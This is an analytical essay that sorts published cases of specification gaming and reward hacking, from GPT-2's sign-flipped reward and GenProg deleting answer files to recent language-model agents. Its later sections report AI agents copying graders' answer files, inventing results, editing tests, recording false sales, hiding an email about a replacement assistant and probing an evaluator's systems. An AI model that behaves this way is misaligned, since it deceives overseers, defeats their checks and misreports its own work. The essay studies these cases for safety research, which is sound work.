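| Mushrooms | Learning which foods are poisonous | Eating every second item | Scoring fault |
| Answer files | Matching the correct output | Deleting the correct output | Scoring fault |
| Timing attack | Recognising images | Timing the hard drive | Scoring fault, doubtful |
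| Eurisko's authorship | Creating valuable items | Claiming credit for them | Scoring fault, doubtful |
| Minecraft crafting | Obtaining tools and materials | Making useless copies appear | Scoring fault, doubtful |
| NetHack Oracle | Finding the Oracle | Hallucinating the Oracle | Scoring fault |

### The reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest bug. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books cheerfully. People picked the most positive of four continuations of each passage. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to get high scores from it. People's instructions were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

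The reward also included a penalty that kept the text natural. For a passage x and a continuation y, the reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write the continuation, and π(y|x) is the probability that the trained version would. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over continuations is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily".

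While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. If they had reversed the whole formula and nothing else, the model would have earned reward for moving away from natural language. Its best policy would have been to answer each passage with a single continuation that combined a low r with a tiny original probability, which would almost certainly be gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not show the code, but two reversals of the penalty would cancel out and leave

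−r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

This formula rewards text that people dislike and still penalises text that the original model would not write.

The best policy under the correct formula gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(r/β). Reversing the sign of r changes this to ρ(y|x)e^(−r/β). Suppose β is 0.5, and the original model continues a passage neutrally 89.9 per cent of the time, cheerfully 10 per cent and explicitly 0.1 per cent. The reward model scores these continuations 0, 1 and −4 respectively. Under the correct formula, the cheerful share rises to about 45 per cent and the explicit share almost vanishes. Under the reversed formula, the explicit share rises to about 77 per cent. Gibberish that also scores −4, but has a probability of one in a billion under the original model, stays below one in a million.

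The real model went further and wrote only explicit text, however innocent the passage. The penalty allowed this. In the published runs on cheerful text, the researchers adjusted β to keep the KL divergence at about 10. If a model switches entirely to a kind of text that it originally wrote a fraction p of the time, the divergence is at least log(1/p). A divergence of 10 therefore allows a complete switch to text that the original model wrote once in about 22,000 attempts.

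The training successfully moved the model towards the best policy for the formula in the code, but nobody had chosen that formula. With the correct sign, the same method produced ordinary cheerful text, which people preferred to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons. The case shows that a small slip can turn a useful objective into a harmful one, and that a stronger optimiser would then do more harm. Although Ziegler and colleagues call the faulty run's result "maximally bad output", it does not show that the intended objective had a strange maximum.

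The fluent text also made the bug more dangerous than a crash or a stream of nonsense. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop training, just as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to halt a production line.

### Clues in the data

The mushroom case comes from an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes networks that classified images of mushrooms. But Lehman and colleagues, who include all three experimenters, describe agents that were rewarded or punished for eating objects such as apples and mushrooms. The experimenters changed which objects were poisonous in each generation, so agents had to learn what was safe during their lives rather than inherit that knowledge.

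The best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could simply eat every second item.

Suppose an agent meets eight kinds of object five times each. If it learns to recognise them, it has to guess once for each kind, so it makes about four mistakes in 40 meetings. An agent that eats every second item has to guess only once, so it outscores even an agent that learns perfectly in the intended way. Randomising the order solved the problem, because alternating then produces about 20 mistakes. The case is a scoring fault because the test data made the score measure something other than learning. Even without that fault, eating every second item would not be an extreme.

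In the timing attack, an evolved image classifier similarly inferred the labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive. Presumably, images with the same label were stored close together, and the drive took longer to read some locations than others. If one kind of image took 8 milliseconds to load and the other took 12, a program could sort them perfectly by load time alone. Storing the images in random order would remove the clue.

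This classification is doubtful because the catalogue's source is a 2013 Hacker News comment by someone called Ierymenko. One could also blame the hardware and call the case an environment fault.

### Deleted answers and stolen credit

GenProg, the program repairer that returned an empty list instead of sorting, also got around another test, which compared each candidate program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test then gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

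*Specification Gaming Examples* says that the solution was to delete the file and output nothing. That would work if the test treated a missing file as an empty one, but such a rule would not explain why broken programs that produced output also got full marks. Perhaps the test counted differences between the two files and counted none when it could not compare them.

Deleting the files gave the candidate that did it little advantage over the others, because every candidate tested afterwards scored just as well. Evolution therefore had little opportunity to favour deletion, which probably arose from a random change. The case resembles reward tampering, but it provides little evidence that optimisation leads towards tampering.

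The researchers could have stored the answers where candidates could not change them, or failed every candidate if the answers were missing. Coding agents that can edit their own tests need similar precautions.

Eurisko, the program that won the spaceship contest, also earned points by falsely listing itself as the author of high-value items. If a program gains points for each valuable item credited to it and can edit the credits, claiming an existing item is easier than creating one. The author list was presumably meant to record who had created each item, so the fault lies in the data behind the score, even though the best policy might look extreme, such as claiming every item. The catalogue's one-sentence summary of a 1984 article does not explain the scoring in enough detail to be sure.

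### Tools that nobody made

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an attempt to train agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and craft tools. A neural network first learned to imitate people by training on about 70,000 hours of online video. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for obtaining each item needed for a diamond pickaxe. It earned 1 point for its first crafting table and nothing for any others. The rewards up to and including an iron pickaxe totaled 24 points. Each diamond pickaxe earned another 8, with no limit on the number.

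Dharna and colleagues report that some agents exploited a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory. The player cannot use it, and the game does not count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. This case is a doubtful example of faulty scoring because the game's glitch also contributed.

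An agent with one of these phantom crafting tables gets its point but cannot make a wooden pickaxe. A real table would earn no extra point, since the agent is rewarded for only one table. Having it would increase the reward only if the agent used it to make something, which an inexperienced agent rarely does.

Agents with extra training on the opening minutes of human play did not get stuck on this glitch. They could already make real tables and tools, which led to much larger rewards. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that often reaches the later items will abandon the glitch even if it rediscovers it.

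The two papers differ about the agents without that extra training. Dharna and colleagues say that these agents failed to learn even what they needed to make a pickaxe, and that the researchers suspected the glitch was the main reason. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the agents learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, ended with about 13 points, and failed only when they had to smelt the iron. It attributes this failure to the imitating network being unlikely to smelt iron in the first place. Mining iron ore normally takes a working stone pickaxe, so these agents can hardly have been stuck with a phantom table. The glitch may have affected other runs, or the furnaces may have been phantoms, since smelting is the first step that requires a working furnace.

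On either account, real crafting scored higher. The agents with extra training reached about 25 points and made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of games. The glitch was therefore a local optimum, and agents that could earn more by playing properly had no reason to use it. This might not be true of every agent, because it is unclear whether the glitch also works for diamond pickaxes. If it does, an agent could earn 8 points each time it repeated a few clicks, and a strong enough optimiser would stop mining altogether.

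### The hallucinated Oracle

In the dungeon game NetHack, greater skill appears to have made an exploit possible. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to compare pairs of messages from the game and choose the one that suggested better progress. They trained a reward model on these choices and used its output as an additional reward for agents. In one task, agents earned 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon.

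The agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, but almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold, then began to hallucinate, which made other monsters look like characters from elsewhere in the game. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the monster happened to look like the Oracle before the agent died or recovered, the software recorded a success.

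Dharna and colleagues report a success rate of 40 per cent. They note that earlier methods had not found the trick, and conclude that stronger search can expose exploits that weaker search misses. The agent did need skill to survive long enough. But the other methods that Klissarov and colleagues tested made no meaningful progress on the task by any route, so their failure to find the trick does not show that more capable versions would have played as intended.

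Changing the language model gives better evidence. When Klissarov and colleagues trained agents using versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the agent trained with the largest version reached the "Oracle" much more consistently. Since that agent usually succeeded by hallucinating, a better-informed reward seems to have made the exploit more common.

However, rewording the instructions to the language model, with almost no change in meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. The 50-point reward and the learning method stayed the same, so a small change in the additional reward was enough to lead the search to a different solution.

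The game worked as intended, since hallucinating players are supposed to see the wrong monsters. The fault was in the detector, which checked what the agent saw instead of what was there. Klissarov and colleagues fixed this by requiring that the agent not be hallucinating. Their method still solved the task, but less often. Finding the real Oracle earned the same reward in both versions, so the lower success rate suggests that hallucinating improved the chances of agents at this skill level. An expert who could reach the real Oracle in nearly every game would gain little from waiting for a yellow mold.

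Greater skill makes difficult exploits possible, but it also increases what an agent can earn by playing as intended. The Minecraft glitch took only a few clicks, so a beginner could use it, and skill mainly improved intended play. The NetHack trick required surviving for thousands of turns, so an agent needed considerable skill before it could use it. An ideal maximiser could exploit the flaw or play as intended perfectly, and would choose whichever scored higher. Neither experiment compared those two scores.

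## Where do learned rewards and learned simulators belong?

The remaining eight of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* involve a reward or simulator learned from data or human judgements. They belong in a separate class, learned-proxy errors, because the program optimised an objective nobody intended even though nobody wrote a wrong line of code. Yudkowsky's definition of edge instantiation covers objectives that people "formalize or teach", so we cannot dismiss these cases as bugs by definition. In most of them the optimiser went beyond the training data, but there is no evidence that it pushed a free variable to the end of its range in any of the eight.

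| Case | What the program learned | What the optimiser found | Beyond the training data? | Extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | What people accept as a grasp | A position between the camera and the object | No | No |
| Hero | Which play scores well | Near misses of a spider | Probably | Only repetition |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Which play scores well | Approaches to a key without taking it | Probably | Only repetition |
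| Private Eye | Which play scores well | Looking left and right | Probably | Only repetition |
| Pong | Which play scores well | Endless volleys | Yes | Only repetition |
| Goal classifier | What success looks like | An odd arm pose | Yes | Unclear |
| Model-based planner | How an arm moves | Actions unlike the recorded ones | Yes | Unclear |
| World Models | How the game Doom works | Movements that prevent fireballs | Yes | No |

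### How a reward model learns

Five of the eight cases use a method from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each moment a reward so that the preferred clips have higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

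P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a prediction of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible, while reinforcement learning trains the agent to collect the predicted reward.

All of this code can work correctly and still produce a bad objective, because the comparisons constrain the reward model only on the clips that people compared. Two reward models that agree on those clips fit the data equally well, even if one gives an enormous reward to behaviour that appears in none of them. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, and feedback covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

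It is better to compare the trained network with what its teachers were trying to teach than to treat it as the objective. If someone had asked them beforehand whether narrowly missing a spider should earn points, they would have said no. One could argue that the network is the objective, because the agent maximises it and it computes exactly what its weights specify, so the scoring works as written. But by the same argument, the reversed reward that taught GPT-2 to write explicit text would also count as working as written, since that code computed exactly what it specified.

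The two kinds of error still differ, because a programmer can find a reversed sign by reading the code, but nobody can find a reward model's mistakes that way. A finite set of comparisons also always leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such exploits are not just a collection of local bugs. It argues that training squeezes many human aims into a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same reward. That explains why an optimiser might settle for whichever is easier to produce, but it does not show that the strange option scores higher, as edge instantiation requires.

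### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the people judging the robot saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

Here the optimiser stayed within the training data. People keep comparing examples of the agent's behaviour as it changes, so they presumably saw this trick and approved of it. In that case, the reward model correctly predicted their choices, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

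The hand's position was not extreme, since moving it further in any direction would have spoiled the illusion of a grasp. The illusion also cannot have looked much better to the judges than a real grasp, which would have satisfied them too. The robot probably hovered because hovering was easier to learn than grasping.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such a case. Dharna and colleagues treat it as a flawed objective, whereas Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" as exploits of the environment, along with rewriting tests. But the camera worked, and the error came from the human judges, who misread the image.

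### Frozen reward models

The Atari cases remove human perception from the problem. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games, mostly with an artificial judge that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score. The full schedule provided 6,800 comparisons over the course of training. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player.

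The researchers then took the reward model from their best run of each game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent in Hero kept shooting at a spider and narrowly missing it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it kept moving towards a key without taking it, and in Private Eye it kept looking left and right.

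Ibarz and colleagues argue that the reward models fitted their comparisons well, which suggests that the trouble came from situations the comparisons did not cover. But the reward model receives only a fraction of a second of play at a time. A near miss looks much like the moment before a hit, and the hundredth near miss looks like the first. Each input may therefore have been familiar even though the long series of misses was new.

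A side effect of reward learning may explain these loops. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. These rewards can speed up learning, as reward-shaping bonuses do. But a potential-based bonus subtracts points when the agent retreats, and nothing makes the reward model do the same.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each of the last five steps towards a key and 5 points for taking it, after which the key disappears. An agent that takes the key earns 10 points. One that keeps walking five steps forward and five steps back earns 5 points per round trip, so it overtakes the first agent on its third approach and has 500 points after 1,000 steps. If the reward model were still learning, the judge would soon see clips of the agent pacing back and forth without taking the key, and the reward for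 approaching it would fall.

Ibarz and colleagues show, for one run of each of these three games, that the reward model scored this behaviour higher than the same agent's earlier and better play. Only the number of repetitions went to an extreme. These would therefore be ordinary loopholes, like the boat race, even if we treated the frozen network as the true objective.

The Pong case is weaker. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably gave the reward model much more data about losing than about winning. If the reward model penalised lost points but gave no reward for won ones, an agent that won every point would have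 received the same reward as one that volleyed forever.

In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When feedback continued, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but new comparisons corrected the problem. This is evidence against the idea that each repair just leads to another strange solution, at least for agents of this strength.

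When people replaced the artificial judge, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. As with the robot hand, continuing feedback from the same source could not correct an error in the feedback itself.

### A classifier that had not seen enough failures

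A robot can also learn its goal from pictures. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the probability of success, as estimated by a classifier trained to tell pictures of success from pictures of failure. When the robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, the classifier gave a probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

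Singh explains that the classifier's training data did not include this kind of failure. To prevent the exploit in advance, the user would have had to supply examples of failures from every situation the robot could reach.

The optimiser clearly went beyond the training data here, but Singh does not say whether any joint was at its limit. At any moment, the pose could not have scored higher than a real success, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The pose could have earned more in total only if the robot reached it sooner than it could have pushed the object into place.

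Singh's group dealt with the problem by alternating between training the robot and training the classifier. In each round, they trained the classifier to distinguish pictures of the robot's latest attempts from the user's pictures of success. An odd pose that earned a high reward in one round therefore became an example of failure in the next. In a later version, the user also labeled between 25 and 75 pictures. Singh reports that, with the alternating method, the classifier's estimates correlated strongly with real success. With the later version, a real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster in slightly over an hour.

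This comes close to testing Yudkowsky's claim about repairs, because the researchers repeatedly repaired the same objective while the robot searched for ways around it. In these tasks, the robot stopped finding new exploits. However, it had only one to four hours of practice, and the user could easily recognise a failure in a picture.

### Simulators learned from data

In the next two cases, the program learned the environment instead of the reward. For *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of a simple version of Doom, with the player acting at random. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other side of a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Neural networks learned from the recordings to compress each picture and to predict the next picture and whether the player would die. A small program called the controller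 then trained entirely inside this learned version of the game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could manipulate the learned simulator more easily because it had access to the simulator's internal state. They add that such exploits usually lead to situations outside the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

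Dharna and colleagues classify this case as an exploit of the environment, along with the agents that surfed on boxes. But a programmer can correct a rule in a physics engine, while a learned simulator has no rule about fireballs to correct. It improves mainly with better data or a better way of learning from the data, much as a reward model does, so the case counts as a learned-proxy error.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game more random. Their simulator predicts several possible futures with different probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the less likely ones occur. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a player acting at random survived 210 steps on average.

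| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The first row shows an error in the simulator, although it looks like an exploit. An optimiser exploits an error only when the error makes some behaviour score higher than others. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. Suppose a monster has a 2 per cent chance of shooting at each step, or odds of 2 to 98. A temperature of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, giving about one chance in 80,000 trillion. Every controller then gets a nearly perfect score, so the search cannot select for dodging.

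The early experiments are better evidence of exploitation because the controller had to move in a particular way to prevent the fireballs. But a controller that dodged perfectly would also have survived all 2,100 steps, and Ha and Schmidhuber do not report that the trick scored higher. Long survival was the aim, so a long game does not count as an extreme.

The model-based planner comes from *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017). A planner searches for a good sequence of actions by predicting the results of many sequences. Mishra and colleagues trained a network to predict the movements of a simulated two-jointed arm, using recordings of the arm making smooth random movements. They warn that a planner using such a network will often choose actions very different from the recorded ones. These actions can have a high predicted reward but fail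 when the arm carries them out.

To prevent this, Mishra and colleagues trained a second network to generate only the kinds of actions found in the recordings, and made the planner choose among those. This kept the search where the predictions were reliable, without changing the reward or the predictions. The excluded actions may have included extreme forces on the joints, but Mishra and colleagues warn about unfamiliar actions, which need not be extreme.

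### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect for language models too, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the truth. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models against these proxies. This let them calculate the true score at every stage, which would have been far too expensive with human judges.

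They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to the same question and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the results had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, the quantity that the penalty in the GPT-2 experiment kept small. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at zero, the gold score R is approximately

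R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The number α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and change smoothly with its size, so researchers can predict the gold score for proxies they have not tested.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The peak therefore always comes at about 37 per cent of the distance at which the score returns to zero, or about 14 per cent if we measure distance by the KL divergence itself. For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.4, and suppose that the proxy's score follows the same formula with a β of only 0.1.

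| KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 3.80 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 6.34 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 9.02 | 0.07 |

Both scores rise up to a divergence of 20, though the proxy score overstates the improvement. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Someone who saw only the proxy score would choose the last row, where almost all of the real improvement has disappeared.

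Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning experiments. A penalty can keep a language model from moving too far from its initial policy, but at a given divergence it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

Larger language models got better gold scores overall and gained less from optimisation. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar for models of different sizes, and so was the divergence at which the gold score peaked. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' claim that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. It doesn't directly contradict that claim, because Wang and colleagues are also considering models that can manipulate a judge or alter the tests, which Gao's experiment did not allow.

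The same curve appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) used GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the gold score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

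The effect of more data is less well understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. It also objects that earlier work usually took the reward model as given, without examining how far a particular set of comparisons allows optimisation to go. With such a law, developers could work out when to stop, or how much more feedback to collect before continuing.

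### Noise, missing data or a true extreme?

A falling gold score resembles edge instantiation but can have several causes. Ordinary noise alone does not explain the fall, because under regressional Goodhart the proxy exaggerates progress, but more selection still improves the true score on average.

Rare, large errors can make the quality of the selected answer fall even if they are unrelated to quality. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy measures it perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to one answer in every 1,000, chosen at random. The answer the proxy ranks highest out of 10 has an average quality of about 1.5, and out of 100, about 2.3. Out of 1,000, the average drops to about 1.4, because a batch that large usually contains at least one overrated answer, which the proxy ranks first however bad it is.

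True utility can also fall without any error in the proxy, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, which depleted the two attributes its proxy left out. Edge instantiation predicts this kind of extremal effect.

Gao's experiment resembles the case of the overrated answers more than that of the recommendation system. The proxies were trained to imitate the gold model and had access to the same text, so the design left out nothing that affected the gold score. If the proxies had imitated the gold model perfectly, there would have been no decline. In the greenhouse case, no amount of data about tomatoes would stop a controller from emptying the well, because the grower's objective doesn't include the village's water.

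The errors in a learned reward may still be systematic. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation leads to answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that superficial signs of quality largely determine how these answers score. This is extremal Goodhart, but it is edge instantiation only if a particular variable also reaches the end of its range.

Length is the most obvious candidate, because people often prefer longer answers and a model can always write more. But Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models, and models optimised further from the original, relied less on simple features such as length. When the researchers corrected for length, answer quality still declined, and the decline may have become worse. Perhaps another feature replaced length, as Yudkowsky would expect, or perhaps length was never the main cause. The curves alone cannot distinguish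 these explanations, because they track only the quality of the answers, not which features they shared.

The gold model is also a learned reward and has its own errors. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not what people would think of the answers the gold model scores highest. To find out, researchers would have to optimise directly against the gold model, show people the resulting answers and check whether any feature of them had become extreme.

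## How do the exploits of current language models sort?

Most of the exploits that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 are ordinary loopholes or faults in a grader or test environment, and only one looks like an extreme maximum. The exploits come from language models working as agents, using software that lets them read files, run commands and write code until they submit an answer. A grader, usually another program, then checks the answer. Researchers often call these exploits "reward hacking", even when the model receives no reward.

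### Cheating in tests of ability

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks. METR defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task did not allow. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it used trial submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it recovered hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

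The cheating made the results hard to interpret. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Cheating may well have scored higher than the model's honest attempts, but it could not have scored higher than a correct solution, which would also have passed.

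In the older cases, the exploit usually broke no stated rule; nobody had told the robot arm not to flip the Lego block. Current models often break explicit instructions. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 records of agents at work, includes 103 in which a model bypassed or ignored the limits of its task without being prompted to. METR warns that the collection does not show how common such behaviour is, partly because of how researchers chose which runs to review. In one of the 103, the model wrote its own training examples although the instructions forbade it. If the objective includes the instructions, this model violated its specification instead of gaming it. Such cases resemble the boat race only if the grader alone is the objective.

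### Shortcuts through longer tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, and the general instructions mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring. Thaman used fixed rules to flag signs of an exploit in the record of each run, then checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that 47 of the flags were correct.

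One task asked for the identifiers of certain events in a 50-megabyte log. A legitimate solution took about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 needed two, because it found the grader's answer file and copied the answers. Like the image classifier that inferred labels from the timing of a hard drive, this counts as a scoring fault because the test data revealed the answers. The classification is doubtful because the fault could instead be in the environment, which gave the model access to the file.

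In another task, the model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, which required only three numbers and a model file, and then submitted plausible made-up numbers and an empty file. The checker worked as programmed but lacked a condition, like the tests that accepted an empty list as sorted. That makes the case an ordinary loophole, but this classification is doubtful because a second, hidden grader recomputed the results and found that the numbers were made up.

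The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. R1-Zero then learned by reinforcement learning, and V3 mainly by imitating examples. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 10.0 to 18.5 and 0.1 to 2.6, do not overlap. But Thaman points out that the later stages of training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

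Thaman then repaired the environment by moving the grader's files out of reach, varying intermediate outputs, verifying each step and checking submissions more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed. Repairs like these would not prevent genuine edge instantiation, such as the greenhouse controller emptying the village well, which requires no access to hidden files. But the models did not train in the repaired environment, so the experiment does not show whether further optimisation would have led to new exploits.

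Exploits became more common when tasks became harder to complete legitimately. Thaman enlarged the data and tightened the time and memory limits but left the same shortcuts available. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, with R1-Zero's rising from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. A model that could easily complete the harder tasks would have less to gain from a shortcut, as with the Minecraft agents that could already make real tools.

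### Settings built around a loophole

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which an unwanted action scores well. Every frontier model tested exploited most of the settings at least occasionally. Grok 4 exploited them most often and the Claude models least often.

Three of the settings contain deliberate scoring faults. In two of them, the model has to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests has the wrong expected output. In the third, a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a particular wrong answer will probably score highest.

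The sales setting has a more natural loophole. On the last day of the quarter, the model records sales with a tool that adds them up. Valid sales cannot reach the quota, but the model's emails include other deals that it could wrongly record, such as a colleague's sale. Recording them scores higher than honest work, but false sales beyond the quota gain nothing. If the model earned an uncapped commission on every recorded sale, the best policy would be an extreme maximum, in which it recorded as many false sales as the tool would accept.

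### Sorting the exploits

| What the model did | What made it possible | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the grader's answers | A file within reach | Scoring fault, doubtful |
| Changed the tests or the grader | Permission to edit them | Scoring fault |
| Gave the wrong output that a test required | A deliberate error in the test | Scoring fault |
| Confused the program that read its output | Weak checks on the format | Scoring fault |
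| Extracted hidden tests | A security hole | Environment fault |
| Invented results for skipped steps | A superficial check | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
| Invented an answer to an empty task | A superficial check | Ordinary loophole |
| Recorded invalid sales | A tool that accepted them | Ordinary loophole |
| Wrote code that worked only on visible tests | Too few tests | Ordinary loophole |
| Withheld a rating link from angry customers | Control over who got the link | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
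| Took an unsafe route in a grid world | A penalty only under supervision | Ordinary loophole |
| Stepped on and off one tile in a grid world | Reward for each visit | Unproven maximum |
| Hid an email about a better assistant | No explicit score | Unproven maximum |
| Tried to crash the grader | Nothing, since crashes earned no credit | Unproven maximum |
| Searched for a bug fix that was not there | Nothing, since the search could not succeed | Unproven maximum |
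| Copied a finished model instead of training one | A score for speed | Extreme maximum, doubtful |

Most of these exploits are faults in graders only if a grader that checks too little counts as faulty. In Thaman's benchmark, skipping required steps or inventing their results made up 31 per cent of exploits, using leaked information 24 per cent, and tampering with the evaluation 19 per cent. Leaks and tampering are faults, but a model that invents results usually exploits a missing condition in a check that works as written.

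Extreme maxima are rare, as expected, because many of these graders award only a pass or a fail, and a model gains nothing by going further once its answer passes. A pass/fail score can still lead to extreme precautions, as with the cauldron, but none of these studies reports any.

The nearest case to edge instantiation comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An error had made one of the institute's cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. A model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The model went far beyond the limits of the task, but it did not gather as many resources as it could, and the attempt failed.

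### A training script that does not train

The possible extreme maximum comes from a task in which a model has to speed up a script that trains another model. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, so lower is better, and the trained model must closely match a reference copy. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer gave this task to o3 ten times, and another language model judged that o3 had cheated every time. The simplest exploit is to skip the training and hand over the reference copy, which a model does in one of the records METR collected.

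Suppose the original script takes 300 seconds, good engineering cuts this to 150, and copying takes 3. The scores are then about 5.7, 5.0 and 1.1, so copying easily beats honest work. Copying also reduces training to zero, and every training step a script omits saves time.

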